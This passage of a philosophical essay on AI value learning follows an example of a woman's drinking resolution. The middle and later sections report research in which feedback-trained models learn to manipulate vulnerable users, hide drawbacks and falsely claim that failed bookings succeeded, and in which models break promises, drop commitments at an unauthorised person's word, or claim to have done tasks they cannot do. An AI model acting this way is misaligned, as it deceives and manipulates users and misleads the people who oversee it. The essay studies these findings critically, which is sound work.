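Any system that learns from people's reasons faces the objection that people may make them up. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist.

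Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried something similar on the kind of task that Bell and colleagues' annotators do. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies, picked the better one and explained why. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked for an explanation showed them the reply they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants didn't report the switch in 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining that people associated the morning star, Venus, with the Devil. When the page showed the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

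If Bell and colleagues' method were applied to that explanation, it might produce the principle that chatbots should be specific and accurate. This would be wrong as an account of the participant's choice, since the participant had rejected the reply. But the participant may well want chatbots to be specific and accurate, and simply not have noticed that this one wasn't. A reason can be false as an explanation of a choice and still express a standard the person holds. A value learner mostly needs the standard, particularly if McGeer is right that people who state their values are partly making up their minds. If we answer the objection this way, though, the learner can no longer use the choice to check the reason.

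Some people who didn't report the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and others wrote something too vague to fit either option. The stakes in the task were also very low. Wu summarises earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Ana would probably notice if someone congratulated her on choosing the champagne.

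Ignoring reasons and trusting only the choices wouldn't help. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the judgements used to train AI don't express preferences, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion on it. When they removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. An annotator who picked a reply almost at random may have had no reason for the choice.

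Other research suggests that people know quite a lot about how they choose. In the studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several attributes and then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. Their answers correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, and the average correlation in each study ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, on how parents choose schools, puts the typical correlation in earlier research lower, at 0.40 to 0.70. What people say accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the weights at a correlation of 0.40, and nearly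 three quarters at 0.86.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Wu's participants had to explain one choice between two texts that meant little to them. The people who gave more accurate reports were describing a pattern in many choices, and they were given the attributes to consider. If these differences explain the results, a learner would do better to ask Ana what matters to her when someone offers her a drink than why she took that particular glass. Blair and colleagues' guesses and the questions behind the values cards are both about patterns of this kind.

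But real values don't come with a list of attributes. One of Blair and colleagues' participants decided several of the car dilemmas by "vibes". In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues think that values often guide people who can't easily put them into words. Before holding workshops with 12 people who used chatbots for research, they had the participants keep a diary of replies that somehow felt wrong, so that the discussion could start from particular cases. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes studying people's values through role-playing games, combining players' own accounts with researchers' notes and a follow-up session. In both projects, people's general statements about their values are only part of the evidence. A friend of Ana's would similarly listen to what she says about drinking and notice which parties she avoids.

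### What later conduct would show

None of the studies of the four systems tracked what people did afterwards. Blair and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, checked their predictions against people's later answers, but those answers were about imaginary cases and came from the same session.

A better test would take months. Suppose Ana and several hundred other people talk about their drinking in the spring. One learner gets only a record of their past choices, a second also gets their written reasons, and a third gets both plus a full conversation with each person. All three then predict what each person will do at parties in the autumn, including kinds of party that never came up. The gap between the first two learners would measure what reasons add, and the gap between the last two would measure what conversation adds. It would also help to have some people answer a fixed list of questions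 for as long as the conversations lasted, since the third learner might otherwise predict better only because people had said more.

If the reasons didn't improve the predictions, it would be hard to keep believing that they had much to do with how people act. If they did, the stockings case would be a poor model of what happens when people explain how they live. The result for any one person could still be hard to interpret. Suppose Ana says in April that weddings are where she most wants to stay sober, and then drinks at two weddings in September. She may have invented the reason, or she may have meant it and slipped, and we can't tell which from the drinks alone.

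Recording what she does next would help. Her April reason still seems to have some influence on her if she is annoyed with herself and asks the waiter at the third wedding not to serve her, but it probably doesn't if she has forgotten giving it. This record would be much better evidence than a count of her drinks for a learner that already assumes people try to repair what they regard as lapses.

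A correct prediction also wouldn't prove that Ana's reason was true when she gave it. Wu cites experiments in which people whose choices had been secretly swapped later chose in line with the swap. Ana might similarly make up a reason in April, like it, and be acting on it by September.

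## Does a learner that takes part change the values it is learning?

Suppose the machine finally asks Ana, "Toasts don't count, do they?" Ana has never thought about it. She says she supposes they don't, and from then on she drinks at toasts with a clear conscience. The machine guessed right, but its guess may have shaped her answer. She might also have agreed if it had asked, "Toasts count too, don't they?"

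Taking part poses a problem for anyone who accepts the constitution claim, that exchanges with others partly settle what a person values. The claim gives a learner a reason to take part, since some answers about a person's values don't exist until someone asks. But a learner that takes part helps to produce those answers, and may then treat them as proof that it had understood the person all along. A learner that silently watches avoids this risk because it can't influence the answers.

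People don't accept every suggestion. When the machine guessed that Ana avoided alcohol because of her sister, she corrected it. So it matters which suggestions people correct and which they absorb.

### Prices and choices

In 1973 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played for real money. One of the pairs of bets was:

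- Bet A: 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- Bet B: 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers split about evenly when they had to choose one, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced B higher about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen A, 87 percent asked more for B.

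Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the number of chips they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. A value learner that asks for prices will therefore conclude that most gamblers prefer B, and one that offers choices will conclude that they have no common favourite, even though both recorded people's answers correctly. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but replicated it.

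Baruch Fischhoff, another psychologist, argued more generally in 1991 that people may have a settled answer to a familiar question but have to work out their answer to an unfamiliar one from a few basic values. The question's wording can affect which of those values come to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the research since then and concludes that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

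This effect is easy to find in a casino, because hardly anyone has a strong preference between two bets that are worth the same. The gamblers' answers also shifted in a predictable direction, so a learner that knows about the effect can allow for it. Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, and that broad values, such as security and benevolence, are fairly persistent.

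A leading question is therefore unlikely to undo Ana's resolution, which she has thought about for months, but it could easily settle whether the resolution covers toasts. Unfortunately, a learner learns most by asking about things Ana hasn't thought about, where its question is also most likely to determine her answer.

### Which Ana should judge?

Armstrong and Mindermann gave Ana a single reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) allow a person to have several, one for each possible state of mind, and the machine's actions can change her state of mind. The machine then needs a way to choose which reward function to use when it compares its options.

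Suppose the machine goes with Ana to ten parties. At each one, it can leave her alone, keep bringing her sparkling water, or talk her into drinking wine. How much she values the evening depends on whether she still holds to her resolution.

| What the machine does | Value to Ana with her resolution | Value to Ana once she has dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 1 | 1 |
| Brings sparkling water | 2 | 1 |
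| Talks her into wine | −5 | 4 |

Suppose also that one evening of wine ends the resolution for good. If the machine brings sparkling water every time, Ana keeps her resolution and the ten evenings are worth 20. If it talks her into wine every time, the first evening is worth −5 to her and the other nine are worth 4 each, but the total depends on who judges the evenings.

| Who judges the ten evenings | Water every time | Wine every time |
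|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is at each party | 20 | 31 |
| Ana as she was at the start | 20 | −50 |
| Ana as she is at the end | 20 | 40 |

Over n parties, water earns 2n points and wine earns 4n − 9, so a machine that tries to please Ana at each party does better by steering her toward wine if there are at least five parties. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. In these cases, a machine that plans far enough ahead and scores each moment by how the person feels at the time will always cause the change if it can keep the changed person happier on average than the original one.

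Systems that recommend videos or articles are often scored this way, because they learn to maximise clicks and people click according to what they want at the time. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is closer to the last row of the table, because people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them. Making the machine plan less far ahead would help in Ana's case, but not in all cases. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it.

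Ana as she was at the start is not always the right judge. Suppose the machine had learned her values a year earlier, when she drank happily. It would treat her resolution as a fault and spend the year trying to undo it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, miserable.

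We can't tell from the numbers whether the steering is bad. Suppose Ana is afraid of water, and the machine talks her into swimming lessons instead of wine. She hates the first lesson and loves all the others. The table could be the same, but many people would think well of a friend who pushed her to go. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their own examples can also seem welcome if a different story is attached to the same mathematics. A learner that knew every reward function Ana could ever have would still need an assumption about which of them counts, and it couldn't get that assumption from the reward functions.

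### Preferences that depend on the learner

Assistance games have a related difficulty. The learning methods of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the person's preferences to change from one round to the next, but their guarantees hold only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The guarantees therefore cover Ana wanting coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, but not her wanting wine on Saturday because of something the machine said on Friday.

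They also prove that some such restriction is necessary. Imagine that in each round Ana wants water, juice or wine, and can signal only by leaving her glass upright or turning it over. Two signals can't distinguish three drinks. But one of the drinks must come up in at most a third of the rounds, so with hindsight a code for the other two would have been right at least two thirds of the time. Suppose an adversary chooses what Ana wants in each round after seeing how she and the machine have played so far. The adversary can always find a drink that they have at most an even chance of getting right. On average, Ana and the machine fall short of the best code by at least 2/3 − 1/2, or one round in six, however long they practise. With five drinks and four signals, the shortfall is large enough that even the guarantee of 63 percent of the best possible reward fails.

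Ana's wants may respond to the machine, but she doesn't pick whichever drink it is least prepared for, as an adversary would. She may well drift towards the drinks it is good at bringing. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond to a learner, but it doesn't show that a learner will fail with an ordinary person.

Even if the guarantees covered Ana, they would be less reassuring than they sound. They compare the machine's performance with the best it could have done for the wants Ana actually had. If the machine talked her into wanting wine every time, it would always bring the right drink, and its performance would be perfect by that measure.

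### How far can a machine move people?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user was wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and tended to rate the model more highly later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

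In another setting, people tempted by things like drugs or theft talked to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Even when only 2 percent of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged them and gave everybody else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity detected no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

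The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. But while a booking assistant trained without the filter learned to say that failed bookings had gone through, one trained with it learned to talk people out of booking. The users were all language models, and the researchers had set some of them up to reward bad behaviour. The experiments are therefore evidence that training on approval can produce a manipulative system, but they don't measure how often it does.

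There is better evidence that a machine can change real people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders argue with people by text about British policy. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about a non-political topic. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by 21.

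Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, so their true remaining effect could easily be zero.

Covert persuasion changed opinion much less than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

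These results don't show that hidden influence is harmless, because the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to influence anyone. The subject never came up for 40 percent of its users. When it did, the chatbot said about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did meet the covert argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than 0.36. But a machine trying to learn Ana's values doesn't have to wait for her to mention a basic income, because her values are what the two of them talk about.

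A machine may also lean towards certain values without being told to. In *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed or adjusted three language models to favour one side of a trade-off, such as independence against security, while a simulated user pushed for the other side over ten turns. In 39 of 48 contests, the side the model favoured by default came out ahead, whether the model or the user argued for it. Some adjustments that seemed to work at first had faded or reversed by the last turns.

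Liscio and colleagues measured the values the models expressed, not any change in users, and they warn against treating the results as evidence about real people. The concern for value learning is indirect. If an engineer tells a machine to respect Ana's caution about drink, it may do so for a few turns and then drift back towards telling her to do whatever feels right. If the conversation is helping to settle what she values, this drift may affect what she comes to value.

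### Friends do it too

A defender of taking part can reply that Ana's friends change her values all the time without wronging her. One says "you don't drink", which strengthens her resolution. Another takes her swimming until she likes it. If McGeer is right, Ana can live up to her values largely because other people expect her to. Someone nobody had influenced would then be worse off than Ana and no freer. A machine that had to avoid all influence couldn't ask her a question, because questions influence people too.

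The reply is right that influence isn't wrong in itself. But some friends talk people out of their resolutions because they want company at the bar, and we think less of them for it. We need a way to distinguish these friends from the friend at the pool.

Ana also has many friends, and they disagree. Her cousin thinks toasts count and her best friend thinks they don't, so she will probably hear both views before she decides. But one language model may talk to millions of people and lean the same way with all of them. The three models that Liscio and colleagues tested all favoured independence over security. A nudge that would be trivial from one friend could matter if everybody got it from the same model.

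### What would make the influence acceptable?

An obvious test is whether the machine influences people openly. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, define manipulation as hidden influence. By this test, the machine may tell Ana, "I think you're being too strict about toasts, and I'd like to change your mind," but it must not try to change her mind without telling her, by repeatedly steering the conversation to how good the champagne is.

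Openness lets Ana be on her guard, but it doesn't make the influence weak. People in Velez and colleagues' open conversation rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did, but it still changed their minds. The covert users noticed something too, rating their chatbot as slightly more biased than the others did, and they were less inclined to keep using it. A machine can also be open only about influence it has detected. It may not have detected that people answer "Toasts don't count, do they?" differently from "Do toasts count?"

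A stricter test allows the machine to change Ana's mind only by giving her reasons she can reject. It could tell her that her sister would be hurt if she toasted the couple with water, because Ana can ask her sister whether that's true. It couldn't flatter her, keep filling her glass, or leave out the drawbacks as the model in the smoking example did.

This is a good description of how a good friend argues, but being able to reject a reason takes time and knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and people could barely tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with how much people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05), and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human speed,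 it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the debaters. To give Ana a real chance of saying no, the machine should therefore offer her one or two reasons that she can check, and then wait. Even then, it would be about as persuasive as an elite debater, which most of her friends are not.

Reciprocity, the idea that someone who tries to change your mind should be willing to let you change theirs, is harder to apply. To argue that toasts don't count, the machine would have to be willing to drop the idea if Ana gave it a good reason. A value learner is meant to adjust to her, but that isn't enough to pass this test, because it could give way without considering her reasons. Gu, Chen and colleagues report in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that, across eleven AI models, chatbots approved of what users had done about 50 percent more often than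 people did, even when users described manipulative or harmful behaviour. If Ana says she deserves a drink, a machine like that will agree and so encourage her to have one.

Gu and colleagues also suspect that people who get used to talking to something so compliant may start to treat each other the same way. In one set of experiments they describe, 1,261 participants worked with the same language model, but only some were told that it was an AI. Those people made more demands of it and afterwards judged a stranger's work somewhat more harshly. The other tests would miss an effect like this, because nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade anyone.

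Still, influence can be acceptable without being reciprocal. A doctor can urge Ana not to drink without being open to her persuading him to drink. It makes more sense to require reciprocity on questions that are Ana's to settle. If the machine's arguments often change what she says about toasts, but hers never change what it says, it is no longer learning from her.

The last test is whether Ana endorses the change after reflection. It would permit the swimming lessons, because she is glad of them. But it might also permit the wine, since by the end of the ten parties Ana rates them at 40. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse her unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, because that leaves her more satisfied, and she ends up content with her fast food. If we judge by her final opinion, the assistant has done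 nothing wrong.

One fix, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, is for the machine to do only what every person Ana could become would rate at least as highly as its doing nothing. By the figures above, ten evenings of sparkling water pass this test. The Ana who keeps her resolution rates them 20, against 10 for doing nothing, and the Ana who has dropped it rates both 10. Ten evenings of wine fail. But if the second Ana found the sparkling water preachy and rated it 0, the water would fail too, even though Ana may never become that person. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their test often permits only inaction.

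The test can also be too lenient, because it adds up the points across a whole plan. Nine evenings of water and one of wine come to 13 points for either Ana, which beats the 10 she would get if the machine left her alone. So the machine could talk her into wine on one evening and still pass the test by serving her well on the other nine.

The philosopher John Christman suggested a better repair in 1991. He argued that whether a desire is someone's own depends on how she came to have it. Roughly, it is her own only if she wouldn't have resisted the process had she paid attention to it, and if the process didn't damage her ability to reflect on it. Ana could read the transcript of what the machine said to her, along with an account of what it was rewarded for. If she learned that it had soothed her worries because contented users give higher ratings, she might well object, even if she still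 liked the wine. She probably wouldn't object to learning that her friend had taken her to the pool expecting her to love it.

Waiting, and having someone else ask, would also help. Most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded within a year, though some of it may have faded because people forgot, not because they reconsidered. Even so, an answer Ana gives her sister after months without the machine is better evidence of what she values than one she gives the machine five minutes after it has made its case.

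So the machine generally shouldn't argue with Ana about the resolution itself unless she asks it to. She has made up her mind, and her friends are already holding her to it. Toasts are different, because there is nothing to learn about them until someone asks. The machine can ask in neutral words, mention a consideration on each side, and say which way it leans, if it does.

A developer could also test how easily a question like this one shapes the answer, by asking a few hundred people with resolutions like Ana's whether toasts count, suggesting to half of them that they do and to the other half that they don't. If most people in both groups agree with the suggestion, then Ana's agreement is very weak evidence of what she thought before the machine spoke. She may still go on to live by her answer, and her friends may hold her to it, but that wouldn't show that the machine had learned a view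 she already held.

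## Must the learner itself be answerable?

When Ana's friend says "I thought you'd stopped" about the wine, Ana can answer that the friend promised not to keep count. The friend then has to explain herself or apologise, and if she goes on counting, Ana will stop telling her things. A machine could make the same remark, but it is less clear that it could owe Ana an explanation, or that it would lose anything if it had none.

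Some philosophers hold that only those in the friend's position really take part in human practices, because other people can challenge the friend and she bears the consequences when she is wrong. They may be right about what taking part means. But to require this of value learners, they would also have to show that a machine outside that position would learn less about Ana.

### Getting it right and answering for it

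*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes two ways of relating to a norm. Suppose someone looks past your shoulder and says "There is a tiger." A program that captions pictures could produce the same sentence. The program's output fits the pattern "given visual features like these, say 'there is a tiger'", which is *norm conformance*. The speaker follows rules with an "ought" in them: someone who sees this ought to believe there is a tiger, and ought to say "There is a tiger" if they want to tell somebody in English.

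The speaker can give these rules as reasons, and other people can dispute them. If the animal is only Tibby, a large and hungry tabby, the speaker has to take the claim back. Someone who thinks it is a leopard can point out that leopards have spots and tigers have stripes. A listener can also reject the rule itself ("Says who?"). *Norm participation* means offering, requesting and disputing norms as reasons.

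People often repair misunderstandings in conversation. Schlangen cites a study across languages in which somebody tried to do so about every 1.4 minutes, and others in which 4 to 5.8 percent of turns in conversations about a task contained a request for clarification. Among infants aged 12 to 18 months, about half of all attempts to communicate led to a repair. Many repairs only deal with a misheard word, though. Open disputes about a norm are rarer. One example is an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables, not fruit, for the purposes of a tax.

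According to Schlangen, the idea that an accurate enough program would never need to repair anything assumes that the training data contain a single correct set of norms. No such set exists for a category like "weed", and probably none exists for "drinking" at Ana's wedding table, where her cousin counts toasts and her best friend doesn't. A program trained on the cousin's labels would reproduce the cousin's judgments but couldn't defend them to the best friend.

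### What current models do when challenged

Schlangen was writing about captioning programs and GPT-3. He thought a system that could keep a coherent set of norms, explain its behavior in terms of them and respond to correction would be partway to using language meaningfully. Current models do some of this, but unevenly.

Language models are still poor at knowing when to ask for clarification. "Who played Annie?" has several right answers, because there are versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that most models could recognise such questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. When the models were just given the question, they asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

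Newer models also tend to guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents ambiguous requests to pick out an item on a website. In 38 of 44 successful runs by two of the models, the agent chose the right item while at least two readings of the request were still possible. A test that scored only the result would have counted these guesses as understanding. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had nine recent models do 74 web tasks for simulated users. When the users put the tasks in their own words, the share of requirements that the agents met fell from 69 to 44 percent. The agents could ask questions, but only 24 percent of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up for the loss, so part of the difficulty is knowing what to ask.

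A good participant gives up a disputed claim if there is a good reason to, and otherwise keeps it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged the answers of four small open models without giving any reason. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens (a few sentences), Qwen3-4B gained nothing from the challenge. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

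Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose it was right a share *a* of the time, abandons right answers at rate *c* and corrects wrong ones at rate *k*. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)k − ac

so a model that starts out right 80 percent of the time gains only if it corrects wrong answers more than four times as readily as it abandons right ones.

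More capable models seem to argue better. Across the sixty models in *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), capability correlated at 0.57 with holding a position and supporting it with evidence. But *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that although some models contradict users' false statements, often indirectly or with mixed signals, their responses failed to correct or prevent people's misconceptions.

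Keeping a commitment also means knowing who can cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models as assistants in a simulated office chat. An employee asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Only that employee, or someone the employee or the operator has authorised, can release the assistant from the promise. After the employee cancelled, the small Qwen3.5-9B did the task anyway in 69 percent of runs. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did that, but it dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 percent. Adding a paragraph that stated who may cancel led both of these models to check with the employee instead. When five of the models kept a written record of their promises, four of them stopped acting on cancelled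 ones.

Models may also break promises when they benefit from doing so. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), nine frontier models publicly announced a move in a game and could then privately make a different one. They departed from their announced move in about 57 percent of scenarios, and most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. The count includes departures that benefited everyone. The games also lasted a single round, so nobody could punish a broken promise later, and people might also break promises more readily if they were never going to meet again.

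### A position that no behaviour can prove

Models therefore already meet Schlangen's description in part. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that they don't participate in norms at all, and that no improvement in their behaviour could change this. He thinks three conditions hold whenever a person and a language model exchange words:

1. Only the person enforces standards of correctness.
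2. Only people bear commitments and answer for the consequences.
3. The model's output has standing only if people take it up.

If a machine tells Ana that there is sherry in the trifle, its words become a claim only when somebody treats them as one. Fenoglio relies on Brandom's account of conversation as scorekeeping, and says that only the person keeps score. Undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice whose members can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. Behaviour can't prove that you occupy that position, just as a wedding guest can't marry anyone by reciting the marriage service perfectly.

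No behaviour could refute this argument, so we have to test it in other ways. One is to ask whether the three conditions separate machines from people. A model that contradicts a user's false statement seems to be enforcing a standard of correctness. Fenoglio can reply that the correction counts only if the user takes it up, but Ana can ignore her friend's corrections too. The difference must be that the friend is entitled to an answer even when Ana ignores her, while the model isn't. That may be true, but the three conditions were supposed to establish it.

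We can also look for an arrangement that would violate the conditions. Suppose an office required managers to answer its assistant's objections, and took away the assistant's right to book rooms after the assistant broke its promises. Fenoglio could say that the company running the assistant was still the only accountable party. But if he would say so no matter how people treated the assistant, his claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about machines from it.

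Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems standing, and rules out only that a machine could acquire it on its own. This concession weakens his argument considerably. He calls the asymmetry a structural consequence of what participation requires, but if new institutions could remove it, it depends on the institutions we have now. These already give standing to things without feelings, such as limited companies, which can make promises, break them and lose lawsuits.

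Behaviour then matters again, because it helps people decide who should have a position. You have to show an examiner that you can drive to get a licence, even though being able to drive doesn't in itself give you one.

Fenoglio is still right that no test score makes a machine answerable for what it tells Ana. But being answerable is different from being correct. The waiter was right about the trifle even though he had no standing to hold Ana to her resolution.

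### Can a machine assert or promise anything?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that the obstacle lies in the machine as well as in the institutions. On their view, only something that others can sanction can make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three conditions for being open to sanction: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that some chatbots may meet the first two, since feedback training adjusts a model according to how credible people find it. They deny that current chatbots meet the third, because there is little reason to think these systems are conscious or care about anything.

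They illustrate the third condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People can track its reliability and it responds to their verdicts, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is warm.

Williams and Bayne agree about the thermometer, but think chatbots are a borderline case. Chatbots can often explain a claim, defend it and take it back. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today. Her answer is more than a noise but not quite an assertion. Williams and Bayne call it *proto-assertion*.

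On another view, the machine speaks for somebody else. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. This view fits a system that issues traffic fines for a police department. It fits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because nobody has endorsed in advance everything the chatbot might say. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that we can't make sense of talking to chatbots without attributing what they say to the chatbots themselves. We would then have to either broaden our idea of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak.

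Both sides use Brandom's theory, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use the theory to explain how language models produce meaning, and find a normative element in feedback training. Fenoglio thinks this training feeds people's assessments into the model without making it an assessor.

Butlin and Viebahn's third condition matters most for promises, because someone who will suffer for breaking her word has a reason to keep it. But if a machine keeps its word because of how engineers trained it, Ana gets her reminder whether or not the machine would suffer for breaking its word.

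### What answerability does for a learner

Being answerable helps a human listener learn what someone values in at least three ways. It exposes the listener's mistakes to correction, gives people a reason to be candid with the listener, and entitles the listener to make demands. A friend usually has all three, but a machine could get them from different sources.

People can correct a machine that nobody can punish. The thermometer improves when people press its button, whether or not recalibration is bad for it. Ana needs a similar way to correct her machine. She should be able to ask why it ordered the trifle, see what it counts as covered by her resolution, change that, and find the change still there next month. Somebody also has to want these corrections to work, and a company that can lose customers or lawsuits has a reason to.

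*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) distinguishes several elements of accountability, including answering questions, keeping logs, facing sanctions and providing remedies. A machine could answer questions and keep logs, while a company bore the sanctions and paid for the remedies.

A company, however, has a strong reason to fix a mistake that thousands of customers notice, but very little reason to care whether one customer's resolution covers toasts. Ana's sister may be more useful for catching a mistake about one person, since she can notice that the machine has misunderstood Ana when Ana doesn't. This could matter because, in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions were more likely to accept its faulty plans.

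How candid people are depends on what could happen to the information they share. People tell a doctor how much they drink partly because the doctor would get into serious trouble for passing it on. An answerable company can offer the same protection. Making the machine suffer as well wouldn't add much, and it would be little comfort to Ana if her sister had already read the transcript.

People may even be more candid with something that can't hold them to account. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health with an animated interviewer. Those who thought a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things than those who thought a person did. Ana might therefore be most willing to tell an embarrassing fact to a machine that can't think less of her, run by a company she can sue. A developer could test this by offering the same assistant with and without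 a legal guarantee of confidentiality, and comparing what people in each group tell it about their drinking with how much alcohol they buy.

It is harder to give a machine the right to make demands. When the friend says "I thought you'd stopped", she expects an answer, and Ana would be rude not to give one, but Ana can ignore a machine that says the same thing. McGeer claims that answering a challenge helps settle what the resolution is. If that is right, the difference matters, because nobody will hold Ana to an answer that only a machine has heard.

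But people can give others the right to make a demand. In Wei and colleagues' office, the employee could name a colleague to decide about the booking. Ana could likewise authorise a machine to challenge her. Her sister, to whom she made a promise, could also have the machine pass on a question, and Ana would then owe the answer to her sister, not to the machine.

The machine couldn't say "you promised *me*" to Ana on these terms. It would have to be someone she can owe things to, and if Butlin and Viebahn are right about interests, it would probably also need something of its own to lose. A friend needs to be able to say this, but a value learner could do its job without ever saying it, provided that somebody else in Ana's life can.

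### A reminder for Saturday

On Thursday, Ana asks an assistant to remind her of her resolution just before Saturday's toasts, and it says it will. If the assistant runs only when she writes to it, it has made what *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls an *empty commitment*, a promise that nothing in the assistant's tools or set-up can carry out.

In one experiment, five models received 293 requests for things like reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and weren't told so, the four small open models failed in 45.9 percent of responses, for example by promising something they couldn't do or claiming they had already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent. Even with the right tool available, every model sometimes made a promise without using it.

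Sanctioning the assistant for an empty promise would be pointless, because the company decided whether the assistant could run on Saturday. The company could give it a scheduler or check its replies before Ana sees them. When the open models had no means of keeping the promise, just telling them what they couldn't do cut their failures nearly in half. So the company should answer for this mistake.

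Suppose the reminder is properly set, and at the wedding Ana's cousin tells the assistant, "Don't bother, she's given that up." The cousin can't release the assistant from a promise to Ana, but she may be telling the truth, so the assistant should ask Ana. Once GPT-6.1 Sol had a written rule about who may cancel, it always checked with the person concerned after a second-hand report like this.

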